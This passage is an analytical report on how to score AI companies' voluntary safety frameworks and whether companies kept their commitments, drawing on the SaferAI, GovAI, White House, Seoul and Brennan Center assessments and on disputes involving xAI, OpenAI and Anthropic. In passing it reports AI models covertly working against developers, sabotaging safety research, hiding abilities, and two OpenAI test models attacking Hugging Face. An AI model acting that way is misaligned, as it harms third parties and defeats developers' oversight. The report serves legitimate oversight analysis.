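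| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | **16%** | 30% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | **11%** | 20% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | **10%** | 19% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | **8%** | 15% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | **18%** | 33% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | **54%** | 100% |

The six companies whose frameworks METR found complete are also SaferAI's top six, although Amazon ties with Microsoft. The two assessments agree fairly well on which frameworks are more complete, but SaferAI's scores for those six range from 18% to 34%, so counting the six frameworks equally hides a nearly twofold difference in strength.

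One reason Nvidia and Cohere scored low is that their frameworks don't focus solely on catastrophe, whereas SaferAI took its criteria from the industries most worried about it. Cohere says it leaves out some severe risks because research on them is immature. It got the highest score of any company, 75%, for ranking risks by likelihood and severity.

Google DeepMind scores one point below Meta. SaferAI attributes the gap to Google DeepMind's more hedged wording and Meta's more explicit commitments to work out how harms could happen and to monitor models after release. Other raters rank the two differently. For example, the Future of Life Institute graded Google DeepMind's framework C and Meta's C-minus in July 2026.

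SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses, and then ranked it third, above those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The raters may have been generous to a text their organisation had worked on. Or they may have marked it fairly, and G42 may have done well because SaferAI had told it what a good framework should contain.

G42's third place also depends on governance. Without that dimension, G42 averages 20% and falls behind Meta and Google DeepMind, which both average 23%. OpenAI would also overtake Anthropic, by 33% to 29%. SaferAI chose to weight the four dimensions equally, but an analyst who cares mostly about safeguards on the models could defend a different order.

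Anthropic's score of 34% is for a policy no longer in force, because SaferAI, like METR, read version 2.2. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says Anthropic's main justification for the February 2026 rewrite was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. Its score could be higher or lower than 34%, because the weaker promise on pausing would lower it and the external review might raise it.

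Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which used 65 criteria and the same scale. They are the closest comparison among SaferAI's own editions. Anthropic then scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The later scores are the same for two of these companies and one or two points lower for the other three. xAI, which fell furthest, had meanwhile issued a new version of its framework that changed "would" to "may" in several places. Differences this small could easily come from judgement, so they aren't good evidence of a trend. The October 2024 ratings don't belong in the series because they covered more than the frameworks.

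### Choosing the yardstick

A score of 34% means 34% of an ideal. SaferAI's criteria describe what its researchers think a mature, high-risk industry would do, and they call the benchmark aspirational. The peer ceiling replaces that ideal with the best that any company has already put in writing. To calculate it, SaferAI took the highest mark on each criterion and combined those marks with the usual weights:

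$$P = \sum_k v_k \max_i x_{ik} = 54\%.$$

Relative strength is then $s_i / P$. Anthropic's 34% becomes 63%, and Cohere's 8% becomes 15%. This multiplies every company's score by about 1.85, so the order of the companies and the ratios between their scores stay the same.

The level that scores are measured against matters a lot when an analyst adds them up. Suppose that 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories earn their strength scores as credit, and the other eight, which lack a suitable framework, earn nothing. The credits total 2.3, or 11% of the signatories, when measured against the ideal, and 4.2, or 21%, when measured against the peer ceiling. Partial credit for METR's nine elements gave 49% for the same companies at about the same date.

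Scoring companies against the peer ceiling avoids penalizing them for failing to do what nobody has worked out how to do. For example, no company expresses its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, and perhaps none could do so convincingly today. The ceiling is lowest in risk analysis, at 39%, where the methods may not exist yet. It is highest in governance, at 75%, where the median is only 20% and companies could borrow risk committees and internal auditors from banking. A low score against the ceiling is hard to excuse, because another AI company has already written down a stronger version of the commitment.

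However, companies can lower the peer ceiling by weakening their promises. If the best frameworks got worse and the ceiling fell from 54% to 45%, OpenAI's score of 33% would rise from 61% to 73% of the ceiling without any change to its policy. This is the same problem SaferAI identifies in frameworks that measure risk against competitors. Rating another company can also raise the ceiling, but never lower it.

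The ceiling is also probably a little too high, because the highest of 12 marks is more likely than the others to be one where the rater was generous. Sixteen of the 65 top marks belong to companies outside the five that SaferAI regards as the frontier leaders, and those companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Some of the top marks are G42's, but leaving G42 out would lower the ceiling by only about a point and a half under the published weights.

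The ideal doesn't change when companies change their frameworks, so it is better for tracking an industry over time. It also suits the question of whether voluntary rules are enough, because an inadequate safeguard doesn't become adequate when every competitor's is worse. But it depends on one organisation's view of good practice. Three of the study's authors, including Campos, also worked on the scheme that supplied the criteria, and a rater who started from different principles would define a score of 100% differently.

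The ideal is the better default for a coverage figure meant to inform regulation. The peer ceiling is better for judging whether a particular company has promised as much as could fairly be asked of it. Publishing both takes one extra column. Anyone who uses the peer ceiling over several years should keep it at its first value, as statisticians keep a base year for prices, so that scores fall if frameworks generally weaken.

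### What the scores leave out

SaferAI mainly scores whether a framework sets out a process and in how much detail, and it can't tell whether the process is good. A company could score well for clear capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also promise outside audits and choose an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to do them properly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

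The reply is fair, but a high strength score may still overstate how much a framework demands. A low score is more informative, since a company that hasn't described a process has promised very little about it.

SaferAI also scores each framework as written. As a guide to conduct, its scores will be too low for a company with good internal practice and a short document, and too high for one that writes well and does little. The researchers reply that their criteria cover things companies should document publicly, even if detailed commitments expose them to legal liability.

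This limit is much less of a problem for an adjusted count, because strength concerns only the written commitment and the observance score covers conduct.

Every mark requires judgement, and the steps in the middle of the scale are wide. A single disagreement between 25% and 50% on a typical criterion moves the overall score by less than half a point, but consistent leniency or severity has a much larger effect. A rater who marked every criterion one step more generously would raise Cohere from 8% to at least 18%, the current median.

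The team reviewed the marks until few disagreements remained, but the study's description of its method doesn't include the raters' initial rate of disagreement. Raters also tend to disagree less when checking an existing mark than when scoring from scratch.

The best safeguard is that SaferAI published its reasoning, so a sceptic can replace any mark and recalculate. Doing so reveals some discrepancies. Nvidia's marks on the three criteria for risk indicators are 10%, 0% and 10%, with weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. These come to about 6%, but the published subtotal is 15%. The difference changes Nvidia's overall score by less than half a point, and an alternative scoring rule may explain it, but the scores are not precise enough to separate Anthropic's 34% from OpenAI's 33%.

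### GovAI's rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a GovAI paper, proposed a way to grade the quality that SaferAI's scores miss. Their rubric has seven criteria in three groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility, robustness | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, even if some of its assumptions were wrong? |
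| Adherence | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Can the company follow it, is it likely to, and do the responsible staff have the resources and independence they need? |
| Assurance | Transparency, external scrutiny | Can outsiders understand the commitments, and do independent experts check them? |

Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. For credibility, a grader asks whether there is a clear causal path from the framework's measures to acceptable risk, whether evidence supports that path, and whether experts agree. Grades run from A to F. A framework that gets a C on a criterion satisfies its core but has notable room for improvement, and the effort behind the framework falls just short of what the stakes require.

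If a company describes its testing in great detail but sets its thresholds too high, SaferAI would probably give it good marks for the description. It should score badly on credibility under GovAI's rubric, because following the framework would not keep risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, which may be true for most frameworks but not for one like this.

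The rubric's drawback is that somebody has to grade the frameworks. Alaga and colleagues illustrated it with five hypothetical frameworks but didn't grade real ones. They suggested applying it through a survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts; a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and then revise; or an audit with access to confidential information and staff. They acknowledged that the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that few people have the expertise to grade, and that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. SaferAI has numbers that an analyst can use now.

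The two approaches also differ on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. In SaferAI's average, they can. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, partly because a framework with Fs on credibility and robustness and As on everything else would not deserve praise. If an A is worth 1 and an F is worth 0, that framework would still average 71%. In a footnote, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three groups of criteria, each with its own weight, which would give this framework zero.

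As written, the weights in that formula would have no effect on comparisons. Multiplying each group's score by a constant multiplies every framework's result by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more than assurance, the weights have to be exponents:

$$s = E^{a} A^{b} R^{c},$$

where $E$, $A$ and $R$ are the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, and a larger exponent makes a low score in that group more costly. For SaferAI's present scores, the choice between averaging and multiplying matters little. The geometric mean of the four dimensions, which multiplies them with equal exponents, puts xAI at 14% instead of 16% and Anthropic at 32% instead of 34%.

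A practical compromise is to start from SaferAI's scores and ask a few independent experts to grade only the credibility of each company's thresholds and safeguards, where a well-written but ineffective framework could most distort the estimate. The experts could lower a company's strength score if its thresholds were plainly too high, and publish their reasons as SaferAI does.

That calculation should exclude the adherence group, which covers whether a company is likely to follow its framework. Graders judge this from the company's resources, its incentives and the way it assigns responsibility. Including adherence in strength and then discounting for observance would penalise the company twice for the same expected failure. Adherence grades are more useful when a framework is too new for the company to have a record of following it.

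## Scoring whether companies did what they promised

Anyone can download a safety framework and score its wording. It is harder to score whether companies kept their promises, because much of the promised work, such as testing models or protecting weights, would happen out of public view. The most detailed attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 signatories on how well their own published documents showed that they had kept the eight White House commitments.

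### How the White House study scored conduct

The White House text doesn't define what would count as keeping each promise, so Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

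For each company, the researchers collected blog posts, technical reports, product policies and similar documents, and used an AI search service to look for more. They accepted only what the company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly because they thought it fairer for companies to control the information that determines their scores. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met, and zero for the others.

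Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people who guessed would also agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.756, and $p_e$ is the chance agreement. If each scorer answered yes about as often as yes appears in the final scores, $p_e$ is about 0.50 and $\kappa$ is about 0.51. Wang and colleagues call their agreement substantial, but 0.51 is usually considered moderate.

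The scorers disagreed on about seven indicators per company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. The one-indicator gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore too small to mean much, but rescoring could not plausibly close the 21-indicator gap between OpenAI and Apple.

| Company | Indicators met, of 30 | Score | Score on protecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% | 67% |
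| Anthropic | 24 | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 23 | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% | 0% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50% | 0% |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50% | 0% |
| Palantir | 11 or 14 | 37% or 47% | 0% or 100% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% | 0% |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40% | 0% |
| Adobe | 11 | 37% | 0% |
| Inflection | 11 | 37% | 0% |
| Stability AI | 11 | 37% | 0% |
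| Apple | 4 | 13% | 0% |

These figures come from the full version of the paper, which Wang and colleagues posted online in August 2025. Its abstract gives the average as 53%, and its results section gives 53.3%. The abridged version in conference proceedings gives 54% in the abstract but the same 53.3% in the results.

Palantir has two scores because the paper contradicts itself. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero on protecting model weights, but the item-by-item scores give it all three points. This also explains why the average for that promise is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. Either way, that promise has the lowest average.

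The average also gives more weight to promises with more indicators. Public reporting has seven and rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If the eight promises counted equally, the average would fall to 49%, and OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would grow from 3 points to 8.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of this gap comes from the scoring method. Companies earned the point for joining a forum that shares information on risks mainly by being members, and Amazon and Anthropic also earned the point for sharing information with other companies this way. Those two points could explain up to 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The rest may reflect better practice, or larger staffs that publish more.

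### What a zero can mean

A company gets a zero if it broke its promise or if it kept the promise but published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept other promises without leaving public evidence.

The problem is most serious for protecting weights, since a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief get around them. The researchers reply that for each of the three indicators, at least one company has disclosed enough to score, so the others could probably say more without harm. That is a good reason to criticise the companies with zeros for their silence, but it doesn't show that their weights are poorly protected.

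Scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promise. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if the company did something else that worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also excluded press reports and leaks, which removed most of the evidence that could have shown a breach. The study therefore measures documented effort and provides little information about violations.

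An analyst can separate these cases by giving each promise one of three codes:

- **Shown kept:** evidence shows that the company did what it promised.
- **Shown broken:** evidence shows that it did not.
- **No evidence:** the available information doesn't settle the matter.

Missing documents usually count as "no evidence". But if a company promised to publish something and a thorough search finds nothing, the promise counts as broken.

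Adobe, for example, met 11 of the 30 indicators. It scored zero on the other 19 because the researchers found no relevant evidence for 10 and insufficient evidence for 9. In one case of insufficient evidence, Adobe tests its Firefly image generator internally, but its documents don't make clear which risks the tests cover. Four of the 19 zeros concern public reporting, including reports on safety evaluations and on the results of adversarial testing. Those four count as shown broken, and the other 15 count as no evidence.

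If $K$, $B$ and $U$ are the numbers of promises shown kept, shown broken and without evidence, observance lies between

$$o_{\min} = \frac{K}{K+B+U} \quad\text{and}\quad o_{\max} = \frac{K+U}{K+B+U}.$$

The table applies the rule to Adobe, Amazon and all 16 companies together. It uses the item-by-item scores, including Palantir's disputed three points.

| | Adobe | Amazon | All 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
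| Shown kept | 11 | 20 | 256 |
| Shown broken | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| No evidence | 15 | 9 | 184 |
| Lowest score | 37% | 67% | 53% |
| Highest score | 87% | 97% | 92% |
| Score if promises without evidence are left out | 73% | 95% | 86% |

Only 40 of the study's 224 zeros come close to showing a breach, so its published average of 53% is a low estimate, and true observance could be anywhere from about half to about nine-tenths. Even those 40 are provisional, because companies often bury documents on their websites or take them down.

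Leaving out the promises without evidence rewards silence, because a company that documented one success and disclosed nothing else would score 100%. The lowest score is a better default if it is labeled "shown kept" and the share of promises without evidence appears beside it. That share is 50% for Adobe, 30% for Amazon and 38% overall. Readers can then see both what the companies have demonstrated and how much is uncertain about what they did.

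### Promises that don't apply to a company

The companies scored highest on watermarking, the commitment to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. They averaged 92%, and 14 of the 16 got full marks. But only eight develop models that produce audio or images, and many of the others earned their points because they had nothing to watermark. Amazon earned the point for audio because its flagship Nova models had no audio capabilities.

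A company with no such models can get 4 of the 30 points this way. Cohere, which builds language models, met 13 of the 30 indicators, or 43%. Without the four on watermarking, it would have met 9 of 26, or 35%.

The study rewards companies for one promise that doesn't apply to them, but penalises them for another, which is to protect model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, and the researchers concede that promising to secure weights makes little sense for them. Yet a company that has published nothing about weight security gets a zero, even if it has no weights worth stealing.

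A company that never released a model covered by its promise has neither kept nor broken it, so a fourth code, "not applicable", would fix both errors by removing the promise from the company's total. To apply this code, the analyst has to know what each company signed. The eight companies that joined in September 2023 made promises about models more powerful than their own best model at the time. For a small developer, that threshold is much lower than the industry-wide one in the original text.

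### Promises too vague to break

The companies also committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. Almost any large company does something about privacy and could do more, so Wang and colleagues had to invent a standard. For trust and safety, a company had to identify such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection met this standard. A more lenient scorer might have passed Amazon, which trains its employees on fairness and privacy.

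Stelling and colleagues found the same problem in the safety frameworks. When a promise is vague, a company's score for keeping it depends mostly on how strict a standard the scorer chose.

It is better to leave vague promises out of the observance score, since the strength score already marks them down and a generous scorer could give full credit for a trivial step. The drawback is that a company with one precise promise and nine vague ones will have an observance score based on a single promise. This is one reason why observance alone makes companies that promise little look better than they should.

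### The Seoul commitments

No one has published an item-by-item study of the Seoul commitments on the scale of the White House one. The closest is the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which rates each signatory. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, released it in February 2025, when companies were due to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project concluded that companies had fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. But it credited several, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

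The tracker's grades are hard to use as observance scores because they combine a judgement of each policy as written with whatever evidence exists about its implementation. Multiplying a SaferAI strength score by a Midas grade would penalize a company twice for the same weak wording. The tracker's maker also described the grades as one opinionated take.

The tracker is more useful for its factual content. Publishing a framework by the deadline is one of the few Seoul commitments that outsiders can code as kept or broken. They would need internal evidence for the others, for example to check whether the company ran its tests at the promised times and whether anyone overrode the results.

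### The elections accord of 2024

Another approach is to ask the companies. In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI-generated election content at the Munich Security Conference. A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, followed up on the accord's eight commitments and published the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The accord concerns a different risk from the safety frameworks, so it doesn't belong in a coverage figure for severe risks, but the method carries over.

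The companies had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published their progress updates that September, and the Brennan Center sent a request in December. For each of these, the researchers rated every commitment as met, partly met, or not met "per self-report", because they accepted the companies' accounts.

About 85% of the companies gave the senator some information, but fewer than half submitted an update for the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three rounds, companies mentioned an average of 66.4% of the commitments in their responses, sometimes with little detail. For example, Stability AI cited its membership of an industry coalition as evidence that it was building resilience across the industry, but did not describe anything it had contributed.

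The method appendix of the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) gives the reasons for its "not met" ratings. In 65.5% of cases, the company had submitted no report, and in the other 34.5%, its report did not address the commitment. Nearly all of these would be "no evidence" under the three-way coding. But the accord also included a pledge of transparency to the public, so a company that reported nothing has broken at least that pledge.

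The same appendix shows that a rating can depend heavily on the form of the report. Google's website update made only a general statement about supporting media literacy, and the commitment on public education was rated "partly met". Google's letter to the senator described election information panels and a €25 million investment in media literacy, and the same commitment was rated "met". The Brennan Center combined the three rounds by taking each company's best rating. That is reasonable if the aim is to credit everything a company has reported, but it favours companies that answered more often.

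The Brennan Center handled two things better than the White House study. It used a "not applicable" rating, so it did not expect ARM, which designs processors, to have content policies for AI-generated material. It also judged companies more strictly on the accord's binding language than on its examples of what a company might do. Its weakness, shared with the White House study, is that the evidence comes from the companies being judged. The Center recommended that signatories to future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of outside experts supervising the auditors.

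### Ranking the evidence

Evidence about observance comes from four kinds of source, and the company controls less of it as one goes down the table.

| Source | What the company controls | What the evidence can show |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | What to disclose, and how to describe it | That the company claims to have acted |
| Outside testers | Access to models and staff, and often some redactions | How models behave, and whether particular claims hold up |
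| Auditors | Usually the choice of auditor and the fee | Whether the company followed its procedures, according to its records |
| Regulators | Little, if the regulator can compel disclosure | Whether the company broke a rule, sometimes with penalties |

Company reports are still useful for claims that anyone can check. Adobe says in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* that it helped found two bodies that develop standards for labelling content. Outsiders can easily confirm that, but they can't easily confirm a company's statement that its model weights are secure.

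The order in the table is a starting point, because an organisation's title can mislead. The weight its findings deserve depends on who chose it as evaluator, who pays it, what it can see, and who can stop publication. METR's findings deserve more weight than those of Accenture, the consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is evaluating Anthropic, even though Accenture looks more like a conventional auditor. METR is a nonprofit with broader rights to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

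Regulators come last in the table because they can demand documents that companies would rather withhold, although they are slow and may start from a mistaken suspicion. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cites some 80 incidents as evidence that the company lost control of its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither regulator has yet established a breach. An analyst should leave an allegation under "no evidence" until the company concedes it or an independent body confirms it.

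Because the evidence varies so much in quality, it helps to record the source for every code. In the White House study, nearly every point is based on the companies' own documents. A second score that counts only independently confirmed promises would be close to zero for all 16 companies, and publishing it would show how little anyone has checked.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This could greatly improve the evidence, because embedded evaluators can examine internal records and interview staff. By early December, both companies had started doing this, on different terms.

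| Host | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture (Faculty) | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
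| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Training runs, through analysis of model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

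Anthropic announced METR's access in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

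METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much was left out, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence.

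OpenAI's arrangements, which it described in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Apollo Research can publish something it learned in conversation with a staff member only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out in advance what its staff will assess, what they expect to publish and what conditions they will work under.

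Critics say this isn't what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

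How an analyst codes OpenAI's conduct depends on the promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that OpenAI's evaluator programme falls short of Altman's pledge but plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which requires an independent external auditor or evaluator. That seems right, because the accord doesn't mention employee-like access. OpenAI's contracts therefore go a long way toward meeting it, although the evaluators must still assess whether the company's internal controls work.

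Altman's pledge is harder to code because it had no deadline. OpenAI has not shown that it kept the pledge, but it describes the current programme as a first phase, so coding the pledge as "shown broken" would be premature. "No evidence" is the best code until Apollo's four months end, around March 2027. Anthropic's pledge can count as kept for METR, but the work with SecureBio and Accenture does not yet meet the same standard.

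Embedded evaluators also provide less evidence about observance than their access suggests. Most of their assignments concern how models behave or how well a company's tests detect misbehaviour. Few involve checking whether the company followed its own safety framework, for instance by running every promised test before a release. A published assessment should therefore change the codes only for the promises it covers, because the presence of evaluators isn't evidence that the company is keeping the others.

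All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent, and a company could end or narrow them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so the promise to hire an auditor will no longer count as voluntary for the companies covered. The auditors' findings, if public, could still help score the promises that remain voluntary.

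## Handling broken, disputed and rewritten commitments

Coding a promise as shown kept, shown broken or without evidence works well when the promise is clear and stays in force. But companies often deny that a promise applied, or replace it with a weaker one before it comes due. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic provide examples of a breach, a dispute and a rewrite, which the score has to treat differently.

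### xAI's late model card

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later. The company's safety framework, then still a draft, implied that it would report test results when it released a major model. The Seoul commitments are a firmer standard, because xAI had signed them and they include public reporting on what models can and cannot do.

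This is about as plain as breaches get, since anyone could see that the report was missing. The natural reading of the Seoul text is that the report should come out with the model, because people need to know a model's limits when they start using it, though a defender of xAI could reply that the text sets no date.

The score should distinguish a late report from one that never appears. Half credit for a late report is a reasonable convention because it gives a company a reason to publish on time, and still to publish if it misses the date.

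A missing model card also matters less than a missing safeguard, so the penalty should depend on the importance of the promise. Let $a_j$ be the importance of promise $j$ and $k_j$ the credit for keeping it, from 0 to 1. Observance is then

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j k_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

If every promise is equally important, this is the "shown kept" share from the previous section. A simple scale gives 1 point to promises about reports and procedures, 2 to those about testing and security, and 4 to those about safeguards and halting. The points are a judgement, so the analyst should set them before looking at any company's record.

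Suppose a company has made three promises about reports, three about testing and security, and two about safeguards and halting, worth 17 points in total. If it publishes one report late, its observance is 97%, and if it never publishes the report, 94%. If it breaks a safeguard promise instead, its observance is 76%. If all promises had equal weight, never publishing the report or breaking the safeguard promise would each lower its observance to 88%.

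Some promises also depend on others. A company that skips its promised tests may never learn that a model has reached a capability threshold, so its promise to add safeguards at that threshold may never take effect. The analyst should record no evidence that the safeguard promise was kept or broken, because the company has made it impossible to check.

A company may also have few recorded breaches because it promised little. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, and called its thresholds effectively non-binding. This makes it hard to show that xAI has broken a promise about them, so only its strength score can reflect this weakness.

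### OpenAI and the meaning of "High"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), this was the first launch the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category. But the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company could not rule out that it did and applied the category as a precaution.

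Within days, the Midas Project, the watchdog behind the Seoul tracker, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). For models with High cyber risk, the framework requires special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

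OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card.

The two sides therefore disagree about both the text and the model. On the text, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored California's SB 53, wrote that he had read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. On the model, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove a lack of autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal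 experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out dangerous cyber abilities, but it skipped the extra safeguards even though it could not definitively rule out autonomy either. Had it been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. This doesn't prove a breach, because a company can be cautious about one threshold without promising to be equally cautious about the others.

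The Midas Project says OpenAI broke a safeguard promise, while OpenAI says the promise never applied. An analyst can't settle this dispute, so it is better to report a range, with one end treating the promise as broken and the other coding it as "not applicable" rather than "shown kept".

Each reading also implies a different strength score, which the analyst has to pair with the observance score from the same reading. In the invented company's case, the critics' reading gives full strength and 76% observance. The company's reading gives 100% observance but narrows the safeguard promise to models with both abilities. If the narrower promise is worth 2 points instead of 4, the framework keeps 15 of its 17 points, or 88% of its strength. Multiplying strength by observance gives a range from 76% to 88%. Pairing the critics' strength score with the company's observance score would wrongly extend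 the range to 100%.

If a table has room for only one number, the lower end of the range is the better choice. Courts often interpret ambiguous wording in a contract against the party that drafted it, since that party could have been clearer. The Midas Project argued similarly that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

### The dispute over "Critical"

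In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a dispute arose over whether an OpenAI model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Safeguards for a Critical model are due during development, and one of the two models was unreleased, so the level determined which safeguards OpenAI had to have in place while it was still testing.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on which level its models have reached, so the company's own classification is weak evidence that a promise did not yet apply. If OpenAI used its February standard, the promise would apply once the company could no longer rule out Critical abilities, probably before it confirmed them.

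The attack doesn't settle the matter either, because it is evidence of what the models could do against one target, while a capability threshold describes a general ability. The analyst should again keep both ends of the range until test results or an outside evaluator can narrow it. If OpenAI later classifies a newer model as Critical, that is only weak evidence about an older one.

One incident may also involve several promises. OpenAI could have classified its models correctly and still failed to secure its tests, or the reverse. Each promise needs its own code, so that a single breach doesn't lower the score for all of them.

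### Anthropic's rewritten pause commitment

Anthropic weakened a promise without breaking it when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described the change as a move from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind while its rivals built equally dangerous models, with little gain in safety. The earlier policy already reflected some of this thinking, since it made an exception for cases where a rival lacked equivalent protection.

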